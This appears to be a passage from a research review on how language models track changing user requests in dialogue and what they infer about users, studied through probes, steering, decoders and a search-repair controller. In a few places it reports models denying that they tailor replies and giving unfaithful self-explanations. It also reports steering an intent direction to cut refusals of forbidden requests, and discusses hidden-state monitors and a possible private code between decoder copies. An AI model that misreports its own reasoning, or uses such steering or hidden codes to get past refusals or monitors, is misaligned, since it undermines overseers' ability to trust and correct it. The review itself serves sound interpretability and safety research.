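Suppose an attention head gives the current value twice as much attention as each old one. The current value then gets 67% of the head's attention to these values if the user has changed the area once, leaving one old value, but only 33% if repeated changes have left four.

Guo and colleagues looked for individual heads in Pythia-160M, a very small model with 144 heads. On new examples, removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of the errors in which the model gave an old value, compared with 9% for removing random heads from the same layers. One influential head put 75% of its attention on the current value when the model was right and 40% when the model gave an old value, but what the head copied from the current value hardly differed between the two cases.

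The attention heads that select an updated value may differ from those that copy a value mentioned only once. In Qwen2.5-7B, rankings of the heads for these two functions were uncorrelated, and only two of the top eight heads for updates were among the top 16 for copying. Researchers who look for retrieval heads in dialogues without corrections could therefore miss the heads that select the new value after a user changes their mind.

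Guo and colleagues also tested attention in their dialogues about preferences, the closest of these tasks to real conversation. They used a program to identify the current and old values, then shifted attention towards the current one in selected heads. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 42% to 89%, so these heads can determine the answer. But before the intervention, Llama's attention to old values was hardly higher when it was wrong than when it was right, so its original errors may have another cause. A simpler version of the method raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy only from 41% to 42%.

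### Updating while reading or computing on demand

A model could work like a dialogue state tracker and store an updated state at a later token as soon as it reads the correction. Or it could leave both mentions as they are and work out the area when it needs it.

In the swap puzzles, such a state might be at the full stop after the instruction to swap. Oh and Demberg copied the hidden state from that full stop into another prompt, which mainly affected the box in question and did not transfer the new contents of all the boxes. Copying the state at the colon before the answer had a stronger and more consistent effect, but this is weak evidence because the answer has to be available at the colon under either hypothesis. It is more telling that information about the sock reached the answer directly from its original mention, without passing through the box that now contained it. An updated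 state spread over many tokens would be harder to detect.

Tang and colleagues, whose probes could not decode the contents of all the boxes at the final word, also tested whether CodeLlama-13B updates a box's contents from layer to layer. If the model applied the operations one after another, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. The team found no such order. The model apparently combines the relevant operations in parallel.

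The model prepares some information as it processes the text. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the hidden state at "jar" contains what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, which makes the model less likely to name the jar later. When they erased the tag, the model often listed the jar again. Erasing the information at the box number had no such effect, which suggests that the tag isn't specific to Box 2. They therefore predicted that the model would wrongly leave out an object whenever it had been removed from any box. They tested this with 300 texts of each kind.

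| Operation in the text | CodeLlama-13B omits the object | Llama 3.1 70B omits the object |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove one of two pills in different boxes | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59% to 74% of the errors of the first two kinds. A model with such a tag might make the same errors in dialogue. If a user wants a hotel in the north and then says "not the north" about the restaurant, the model might drop the north for the hotel too. The bottom row corresponds to a user who rejects the north and later returns to it. Llama 3.1 70B almost always handled the box version of this case correctly, so the weakness may matter less in larger models.

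The timing of errors in Pythia-160M also suggests that the model's answer can still change after the update. Guo and colleagues cut texts off at different points and asked for the current value. In 39 of 121 failures, the model favoured the old value immediately after the update. In the other 82, it did so only after reading more text. Correcting the key of the new value prevented 93% of errors if the question came right after the update, but only 9% if the rest of the text, which mentioned the old value again, came in between. The larger models made too few errors for this analysis.

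*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) reports an apparently contrary result. In its stories, people pick up objects, carry them between rooms and put them down. A decoder read Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the end of each sentence and recovered the objects' locations with 98.1% accuracy. But the decoder itself carried information from one sentence to the next and applied the rule that an object moves with whoever holds it. It scored 98.5% when given only the input vectors of each sentence's words, before the model had processed them. Liu therefore says that high accuracy doesn't show that the model maintains the locations as it reads.

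A version that treated each sentence separately but still applied the rule about carried objects scored only 46.2%. It should have scored much higher if every full stop contained a complete, easily readable record of the story so far. Such a record might still exist in another layer or at other tokens.

The evidence favours the view that the model computes the current value on demand, using bindings, addresses and tags it creates while reading. This conclusion applies best to texts that name every object and end with a clear question. Tang and colleagues note that small models trained in earlier work to track rearrangements did combine the changes step by step across layers. They suspect that models don't need to do this when each operation names its objects.

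### From boxes to dialogue

Task-oriented dialogue has two speakers, so the model may confuse an area that the assistant proposed with one that the user accepted. In the preference dialogues of Guo and colleagues, by contrast, the assistant mostly just acknowledges each change. Users in task-oriented dialogue also make implicit corrections, such as "That's too far from the station", which name neither the slot nor the new value, whereas the box puzzles state every change explicitly.

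In the swap puzzles, each object appears in only one box, but several dialogue slots can have the same value, as when the hotel and the restaurant are both in the north. Names and times often span several tokens, which may matter because binding IDs from a task with long attributes reached only 47% accuracy when transferred to the capitals task. A user who asks for a phone number gives no value to retrieve. Each puzzle also specifies which box to report, while an assistant has to decide which slots belong in the search.

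Attention alone could not show that the same heads work in dialogue. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* describes a sensible first step: taking candidate heads from patching and keeping those that draw most on the content words of real dialogues. This narrows the list but doesn't establish what the heads do there. The heads also need not be the same in both tasks. In CodeLlama-13B, Tang and colleagues found little overlap between some of the heads that bind objects in the opening description and those that bind objects added later, although the two groups could largely substitute for each other.

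A better test would select the heads using box puzzles and then intervene on those same heads in dialogues. The pairs in which a user confirms or withdraws a change suit this test. Copying the pointer heads' attention weights from one dialogue to the other should make the model choose the other area, even when the two dialogues use different areas. Disabling the heads should impair the choice after a correction more than disabling random heads from the same layers, but have little effect on recall of values the user stated only once. The effects should persist when corrections are implicit and when the assistant repeats an old value.

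Oh and Demberg's study and Dokme and Heck's study have only one model in common, Llama 3.1 8B, and it did no better than chance on the dialogue pairs. Llama 3.1 70B got most of them right and would be a better choice, but researchers would first have to find its rebinding circuit.

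## Reading what the model believes the user wants

A dialogue state records what the user has asked for, but a model can also infer things about the user. If a user wants a cheap restaurant and mentions an exam the next morning, the model may infer that the user is a student and later suggest a hostel, even though the user gave no price range for accommodation. Chen, Wu and colleagues report in *What Kind of User Are You?* that several open chatbots have directions in their hidden states that correspond to such inferences. These can include the user's background, knowledge, trust in the assistant and purpose.

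### Why the labels must come from the model

The conversation shows whether a label such as "area: centre" is correct. A label such as "low income" is ambiguous, because it could describe the user's actual income or the model's belief about it. Only the belief can explain why the assistant suggested a hostel. A probe trained on users' actual incomes might learn signs of poverty that the model never acts on, and its reading would be scored as wrong whenever it correctly identified a mistaken belief.

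What a model believes the user wants can differ a lot from what the user actually wants. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave models formal planning problems in which the user had stated only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the user had in mind and had to name the missing goals. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model they tested, found 44% to 75% of the missing goals with the better of two prompts, depending on the type of problem. It named exactly the right ones in 15% to 56% of cases. None of the models asked the user a question on its own initiative.

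Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, define their target as the model's revealed belief about the user, which they infer from how the model treats the user. They add a question to the conversation, such as where to renew a driving licence, and a second language model judges what the reply implies about the user. If the reply names an office in Tokyo, the revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

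The added request can create the belief it is meant to reveal. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, they found only two requests without a strong bias of this kind, one for a Wikipedia infobox and one for an obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only in Llama 3.1 8B.

Asking the model directly is simpler, but its answer may not match its behaviour. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández studied how models respond to stereotyped cues over several turns. They cite earlier evidence that models deny tailoring their replies to the user and that models' explanations of their own reasoning tend to be unfaithful, so they used linear probes as well as questions.

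### Distilling a belief into 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the labels from the model's own answers, then look for a small part of the hidden state that can reproduce those answers. The procedure has five steps.

1. Show the model a conversation followed by multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability of each answer. These probabilities, b, are the beliefs.
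2. Run the model on the conversation without the questions and take the hidden state h of the last token at one chosen layer. This copy of the model is the teacher.
3. Compress h into a user vector, v = A h. The read map A is a matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 128.
4. Give a second copy, the student, a question about the user without the conversation. Add the user vector to its hidden state at the same layer, h′ = h(student) + B v, where the write map B turns the 128 numbers back into 4,096.
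5. Adjust A and B until the student's answer probabilities, q, are as close as possible to b. The language model itself stays frozen.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical:

KL(b, q) = Σ b(k) log( b(k) / q(k) ), with the sum over all answers k.

Suppose the model reads the conversation and assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the user having a low, middle or high income. Without any information about the user, the student assigns 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the divergence is 0.59 with natural logarithms. If the user vector changes the student's probabilities to 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, the divergence falls to 0.007. The student never sees the conversation, so any information it has about this user must have come through the vector's 128 numbers.

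The questions cover 13 attributes, each with two to six possible values. Five are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The other eight describe how the user approaches the assistant, and include trust in AI, emotional state, interest in the truth and intent. Intent is only labeled benign or adversarial, so it doesn't identify a specific purpose such as feeding a party of twelve.

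Models often favour an option because of its letter or wording, so Holmov and colleagues used several versions of each question, paired every value with every letter, and averaged the results. On average, 72% to 78% of the versions agreed with the most common answer, depending on the model. For intent, 92% to 95% agreed. Agreement can't fall below 50% for an attribute with two values, so some of these beliefs depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

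They trained the maps on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3 7B, using about 58,000 conversations and prompts. Roughly 27,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and 31,000 from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts. They set aside about 7,000 for testing.

### Reading and writing the belief

Holmov and colleagues tested reading by training linear probes to predict the model's most likely answer from the user vector. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual values, so rare values count as much as common ones.

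To test writing to the hidden state, the researchers averaged the user vectors from conversations in which the model believed the user was, for example, male, and did the same for female. They added the difference between the two averages to the hidden state through B and counted how many answers about the user's gender flipped. Ordinary steering follows the same steps with full hidden states instead of user vectors. There were 86 pairs of values with 50 conversations each, or 4,300 tests per model.

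| Model | F1, full hidden state | F1, user vector | F1, random vectors | Flipped, user vector | Flipped, ordinary steering | Flipped, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector keeps nearly everything that a linear probe can read from a hidden state 32 times its size. The probe reads the hidden state before the model is asked anything about the user, so the model doesn't form these beliefs entirely on demand. Slot values seem different, since Dokme and Heck's probes could hardly read them before the model needed them. However, choosing between "low", "middle" and "high" is also much easier than naming a restaurant.

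The experiments don't include a classifier that sees only the text, which would be a much stronger baseline for reading than random vectors. A phrase like "my wife's pension" already suggests the user's age, gender and marital status.

The writing results need caution for a different reason. Training adjusted B specifically to change answers to these multiple-choice questions, and the test then counted changed answers to the same kind of question, while ordinary steering had no such training. Its 21% on Llama 3.1 8B therefore shows only that a difference between averages is a poor way to change the model's belief, not that the full hidden state lacks a usable one. The choice of layer was fair, since the researchers chose each model's layer by how well the full hidden states worked there.

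Replacing B with a random map of the same shape while keeping the user vector made steering worse for 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama 3.1 8B, but only for 62 on Qwen3-8B. Adding a random vector also changed Qwen3-8B's answer in 27% of tests, so about half of its 51% steering result could come simply from disturbing the model.

The intervention also changes attributes it doesn't target. On Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 37% of the answers about the other 12 attributes. Some of this may be reasonable, because a model that newly classifies a user as hostile should probably also lower its estimate of the user's trust. But these side effects make it hard to tell whether a later change in behaviour is due to the one attribute the researchers meant to edit.

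Most user vectors point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. The average vector represents a kind of default user. The probes classified this user as a male, middle-income European with benign intent, no political leaning and a neutral mood, but only the prediction of benign intent had high confidence. Holmov and colleagues suspect that the training conversations shaped this default.

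Variation around the average is similar in all three models. A single rotation, fitted to the average vectors for each value, was enough to map user vectors from one model to another. When the two models disagreed about the user, the second model's probe read the first model's belief from the rotated vectors 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This is good evidence of a shared layout, but all three sets of maps were trained on the same conversations and questions, which probably helped the transfer.

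### Stated and inferred attributes

Researchers often train probes for user attributes on prompts that state the attribute, since these are easy to generate and label. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes also work in ordinary conversation. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of unrelated tasks, trained probes on the 15,000 prompts this produced, and compared them with probes trained on natural conversations. The table gives macro-F1 for probes on the full hidden state. Guessing would score about 0.34.

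| Model | Trained on statements, tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on statements | Trained on conversations, tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The probe could have scored 0.99 just by recognizing sentences, because each value had only four fixed sentences and the test prompts combined those same sentences with new tasks. Recognizing them would not help in a natural conversation, where they don't appear. The labels also changed between the two tests, from what the user had said to what the model believed.

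Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated cues can produce representations that differ substantially from those in natural conversation. The difference looks smaller in the last two columns. Probes that were not trained on the fixed sentences still scored well above chance on them, and on Llama 3.1 8B they did as well as on conversations. The model seems to represent stated and inferred income in partly the same way, while a probe trained only on the statements learns the easier cue. Either way, when monitoring an assistant, a high score on self-descriptions is almost no evidence of how well the probe will do with users who never describe themselves.

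Choi and colleagues found something similar. They trained linear probes on artificial prompts in which the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message) revealed the attribute. A more flexible decoder trained on the same kind of prompts did better than these probes on other kinds of text.

### Inferred intent and refusal

If the model's belief about the user's intent affects its behavior, changing that belief should change its response to the same request. Holmov and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with requests that the model normally refuses. For 390 prompts from another set of forbidden questions, they first measured how far each user vector lay along the direction from adversarial to benign intent. This position alone predicted refusals with 88% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94.

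The prediction alone is weak evidence that the model has a belief about the user. The prompts contained different requests, and a harmful request makes the model more likely both to refuse and to represent the user as having harmful intent. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore kept the text of each harmful request the same and moved only the user vector towards benign intent.

| Change to the hidden state | Requests refused |
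|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Intent, from adversarial to benign | 62% |
| Gender, from female to male | 87% |
| Random directions of the same size | 87% |

Any disturbance of this size lowers refusals by 11 percentage points, and the change of intent lowers them by another 25. The direction therefore contains information that the model uses in determining whether to refuse. The model still refused most requests, so its refusals also depend on other information.

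It is less certain whether that "something" is a belief about the user. The direction is the difference between the averages for conversations the model classified as adversarial and those it classified as benign. Those two groups surely differ in what users asked for as well as in what they seemed to want, so the direction could represent how harmful the request is. Similarly, the probes for malicious requests that Wang and colleagues tested had picked up phrasing along with harm. The gender control doesn't rule out that the direction represents the request's harmfulness, because gender has little to do with what a request contains.

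The directions for intent, trust, error tolerance and hostility were also almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Holmov and colleagues take this to mean that the model places these attributes on a single axis. The choice of data could also explain the similarity. If the adversarial prompts tend to fall at one end of all four attributes and the ordinary conversations at the other, all four directions will mostly reflect the difference between the two collections. A cleaner test would use pairs in which a locksmith and a burglar ask the same question about a lock, so that intent can't be predicted from the request.

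An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) comes close to this design. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers and put a sentence before each one suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the added sentence, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% with it. Weakening a single internal feature related to refusal restored accuracy to 93%, which shows that the model could still answer the questions. The researchers traced the drop to features that detect harm, which combined with the refusal feature to draw attention away from the correct option.

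Anthropic describes these results as preliminary. They complement those from Belief Self-Distillation, which changes the model's internal state while keeping the text constant. This experiment varies the stated purpose of the same question, which makes it harder to argue that only the question's content matters. However, the added sentence contains alarming words of its own and states the intent outright, so the model does not have to infer anything subtle.

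### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can only choose from a fixed list, which rarely includes the interesting purposes. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes a more flexible method, in which a second language model, the decoder, receives hidden states from the first and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. One could ask the decoder why the user wants a restaurant near the station, and it might reply that the user has a train to catch.

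Labels are again hard to get, because nobody can look up what a hidden state means. *LatentQA*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, has another language model write prompts that should put the first model into a particular state, together with questions and answers about that state. The decoder then learns to give those answers from the first model's hidden states. The answers describe each prompt's intended effect, which may differ from its actual effect.

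Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only examples in which the model's reply reflected what the system prompt revealed about the user. Each system prompt revealed one of 80 attributes, such as how often the user exercises, and was followed by a user message for which that attribute matters, such as a question about calories. The filtering left about 79,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 110,000 for Llama 3.1 70B.

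Each decoder started as a copy of the model whose hidden states it would interpret. Its input was a row of question marks followed by a question about the user. The researchers replaced the vectors of the question marks with the model's hidden states from the user's message. They left out the hidden states from the system prompt, which stated the attribute, so the decoder had to rely on what the model had carried forward to the user's message.

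The hardest test used PRISM, a set of real conversations whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder for Llama 3.1 8B identified the participant's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the participants' real gender did. This suggests that the decoder tracks the model's belief more closely than the truth.

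With Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder got the participants' gender right 47% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% of the time in free text and 6% with multiple-choice questions. Choosing "male" or "female" at random would probably have done about as well as the decoder, so the poor results from direct questions matter more. Belief Self-Distillation takes its labels from direct multiple-choice questions. These often worked well on Llama 3.1 8B, but they may be a poor source of labels for larger models, which could be less likely to state a guess about a user's gender.

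Researchers disagree about how far such decoders generalize. Choi and colleagues tested the decoder on six attributes withheld from training, and it usually identified them about as well as asking the model free-form questions, or better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) objects that earlier decoders, including this one, were trained and tested narrowly, and describes decoders trained on a wider range of tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalization among the method's open problems.

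Attempts to reproduce *LatentQA* have also had mixed results. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt using the released code and trained decoder. Choi and colleagues trained their own decoder on the original data, and it read user attributes well, almost perfectly on one set of self-descriptions, so the method can evidently work even if the released version is hard to run.

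### When is a fluent description faithful?

A decoder is a language model, so it will produce a plausible account of a restaurant customer whether or not the hidden states support it. Even a correct account may reveal little, because the decoder could recover some of the user's words from the hidden states and work out for itself that the user is a student. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises the right question, which is whether such descriptions contain anything that a reader of the conversation couldn't have worked out.

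A decoder may match the model's mistaken beliefs without reading them from the hidden states. If it began as a copy of the model, it probably shares the model's stereotypes and would draw the same wrong conclusion from the same words. One remedy is to restrict what the decoder receives. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder first reduces the hidden states to a short list of active concepts, and the decoder must answer from that list. A person can then inspect the concepts behind an answer, though the decoder may still infer more from them than they support.

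Interventions provide a stronger test. Choi and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until the decoder predicted a different attribute, for example male instead of female, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. It usually did when the decoder read every layer, but it changed much less when the decoder read only a middle layer, even though both decoders had been equally accurate. With the middle-layer decoder, the adjustment had mostly changed information that the decoder read but the model did not use.

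They also tested the reverse by finding and strengthening groups of 8 to 26 neurons that made the model treat the user as someone from France, India or South Korea. The decoders' reports followed the change in behaviour fairly closely, and the single-layer decoder did as well as the other. A decoder can therefore be useful for detecting changes in a belief even if it can't be used to make them.

All these methods depend on examples for which researchers think they know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using reconstruction. One copy of the model turns a hidden state h into a written description, and another copy tries to rebuild the hidden state, ĥ, from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate copy. The score is the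 fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²),

which is 0 if the second copy does no better than always giving the average hidden state, and 1 if it is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, the researchers use reconstruction because they can't check directly whether a description is accurate.

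A description that lets the hidden state be reconstructed carries information about that state, but its sentences may still be false. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the initial training, and a penalty for drifting from it, to keep the text readable. The descriptions do contain false details, and one for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. In a restaurant dialogue, "the user is short of money" would therefore be more trustworthy than "the user has £15 to spend".

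The method has nevertheless exposed a model's mistaken belief about users. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word alone hadn't caused the error. The descriptions led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. This finding supports the descriptions better than their fluency does, because the researchers confirmed the explanation in data that the decoder had not produced.

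Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour changed to match. They took a description of a model about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the hidden state from both versions and added the difference to the model. About half the time, the model then wrote a rhyme that matched the edit. An equivalent test for user intent would change "wants to eat before a train" to "wants a long dinner" and check whether the assistant recommends a different restaurant. It would also need to check that the area and price range stay the same, because many other beliefs changed when Holmov and colleagues edited one.

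*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift in the Anthropic team's work from trying to explain models completely towards research with more immediate uses in safety. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their output may reveal less. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's hidden states directly. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have behaved in unwanted ways, and investigations of these incidents often depend on finding out what the model was thinking when it acted.

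## Explaining and correcting wrong actions

An assistant that searches for the wrong restaurant might have made the same mistake if the user had given every detail at once. To test whether the conversation caused the error, researchers give models the same task in a single message and over several turns. If a model fails only over several turns, measurements of its hidden states can help explain what went wrong and sometimes help correct the search before it runs.

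### The same request in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* used 600 tasks with known answers, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a maths problem. The researchers split each task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average in these conversations than when they received the original task in one message. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the tasks explains little of the loss.

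The models also became much less consistent. Across ten runs of each conversation, scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often proposed a complete answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answer in later turns.

Repeating the user's earlier information in every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%, and repeating it once at the end raised the score to 77%, compared with 93% for the original message. These scores are evidence against the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), which attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what the model understands. By the last turn, the user had expressed everything, but the model's earlier answers were still in the conversation.

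*TurnFlow* (2026) also found that many failures disappeared when models received all the facts in one prompt. For example, models gradually agreed to growing demands that exceeded the available capacity, but were more likely to refuse when they saw all the demands together.

The size of the loss depends on the task and the model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports an average loss of 11.7% for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33% when the original experiments were repeated with newer models.

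### When the user's intent changes

The simulated users in these experiments only add information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also simulates users who change their minds. It describes intent as a function, such as finding a restaurant, with arguments such as the city and the cuisine. In each turn, the user can reveal an argument, revise one, or switch to a related function, such as booking a table.

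Changing the user's intent usually changes the right answer, so new conversations would take a lot of work to label. Tack and colleagues avoid this by starting from a task with a known answer. They make that task the user's intent in the last turn and use GPT 5.1 to write a conversation history that leads up to it. If the original task were to find a cheap restaurant in the centre, the user might first ask about museums in the north, then switch to restaurants, and later correct the area. Because the final intent matches the original task, the original test can score the final answer.

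In the main experiment, each kind of change occurs twice, for a total of six changes over at most seven turns. The table shows percent accuracy for the single message and the conversation.

| Model | Grade-school maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
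| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

Several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly on searching and reading files, so the zeros for software repair don't mean that the models misunderstood every request. The smaller differences in the software repair column are also uncertain because it covers only 50 tasks, and GPT 5.5's drop of six points is only three tasks.

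The maths results are more reliable because they cover 200 problems and Tack and colleagues checked whether conversation length explained the drop in accuracy. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% with three changes over four turns, and 87.5% when repeated messages extended the same conversation to seven turns. With six changes over seven turns, it scored 82.0%.

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from switching tasks. GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% on the maths problems after two revised arguments, 96.0% after two revealed ones, and 87.5% after two task switches. A single change from the north to the centre would therefore probably cause it little trouble.

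When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time with two revisions but only 82% with two switches. But losing track of the intent doesn't explain every error. After switches, GPT 5.5 got 65% of the database queries right. Restating the user's exact current intent in every turn raised this to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single message.

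Some of the weakness seems to come from training. Fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on such conversations raised the maths score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 64% to 76% without lowering its score on single messages. But Tack and colleagues didn't examine the internals of any of the models, so we can't tell from their results whether a model that gave a wrong answer lacked the right information or failed to use it.

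### Sorting missing constraints

Dokme and Heck tried to make this distinction in smaller models. A simulated user looked for a hotel, restaurant or attraction. The model wrote a search, a program ran it on the MultiWOZ database, and the model replied to the user. The researchers then examined omissions, which are constraints that the user gave but the model left out of the search.

They took two measurements for each omission. A probe at the decision site estimated the probability that the user had constrained the slot. The researchers then gave the model the start of a search that ended with the slot name, such as "domain: restaurant; area:", and calculated

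z = log P(current value) − log P(strongest competing value).

The two measurements determine the label.

| Probability from the probe | Value the model favours | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or lower | any | structure |
| between 0.30 and 0.70 | any | ambiguous |
| 0.70 or higher | a competing value (z below 0) | binding |
| 0.70 or higher | the current value (z above 0) | deployment |

Suppose that after the third turn of the restaurant dialogue, the model writes "domain: restaurant; food: italian; pricerange: cheap" and leaves out the area. The following numbers are invented. The probe gives a probability of 0.85 that the user has constrained the area. After "area:", the model assigns 0.60 to "centre" and 0.20 to "north", so z = log 3 ≈ 1.1. This is a deployment failure, because the model appears to have the right information but didn't include it in the search. If the two areas' probabilities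 were swapped, it would be a binding failure. If the probe had given 0.10, it would be a structure failure, whichever area the model favoured.

Dokme and Heck tested whether the labels are useful with a method they call slot forcing. They kept the model's own search, added only the name of the missing slot, and let the model write the value. In the example, they would add "area:" and count the omission as repaired if the model wrote "centre".

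| Label | Qwen2.5-7B, omissions | Repaired | Llama 3.1 8B, omissions | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
| Ambiguous | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

Slot forcing repaired deployment failures more often than structure failures in all six models tested. Deployment failures accounted for 55% of omissions in OLMo 2 7B but only 11% in Mistral 7B.

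The low repair rate for binding failures follows almost directly from the definition, since the label already means that the model ranks another value higher after the slot name. The definition of deployment failures likewise helps explain their high repair rate. Structure failures are a mixed category, because once the probe gives a low probability, the rule doesn't consider which value the model ranks highest. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the right value in almost half of these cases, so the value was often available, and the probe may have missed that the slot was active. Dokme and Heck therefore treat the labels as predictions of which repair will work rather than as evidence of separate mechanisms.

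### Searches that use an old value

The rule covers only missing constraints, so it doesn't apply when the model writes "area: north" after the user has switched to the centre. Such errors were rare in the simulated conversations. Qwen2.5-7B searched with only the old value in 29 of 753 cases where the user had mentioned both an old and a current value, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 121 of 884.

This seems surprising because Qwen2.5-7B did so badly on the counterfactual pairs. A likely reason is that simulated users rarely return to an earlier value, so a model can usually succeed by favouring the latest one.

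When a model had used the old value in a search, Dokme and Heck blocked attention to the old mention and let the model write the search again. This corrected 17 of Qwen2.5-7B's 29 errors and 47 of Llama 3.1 8B's 121. Blocking unrelated values or random text corrected 7% to 11% of the errors. Among searches that had been correct, blocking the old mention broke almost none, while blocking the current mention broke 90% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 84% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

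The old mention therefore caused many of these errors. An assistant couldn't use this method as it stands, because the researchers needed the correct labels to know which mention to block.

### The State–Action Controller

For practical use, Dokme and Heck built the State–Action Controller, a program that edits the model's searches before they reach the database.

1. The model writes its search as usual, and the probe estimates the probability that each slot is active.
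2. The controller proposes adding a missing slot if its probability is above 0.70 and deleting a slot from the search if its probability is below 0.50.
3. It cancels a deletion if the user's latest statement about the slot gives a value.
4. For an added slot, it takes the latest value from the user's own messages. It replaces a value already in the search only if the user later gave a different one in a sentence that signals a change.
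5. It checks the values against the database and keeps the original search if the edited one is invalid.

In the restaurant example, the controller would add "area: centre". Values are hard to read at the decision site, so the probe supplies only the slot, and the controller chooses the value by the rule "take the area mentioned last". If the user had said "ignore that change" without naming the north again, the controller would probably add the centre by mistake.

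The test used five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 simulated goals for each model. For one comparison, the researchers trained T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, to write out the full dialogue state, using the same 22,083 decisions that were used to train the controller's probe. For another, they gave the original model ten examples and prompted it to write out the state. The table gives averages over the five models.

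| Method | Exact searches | Task success | Correct searches kept | Wrong searches corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | – | – |
| Prompted to write the state | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
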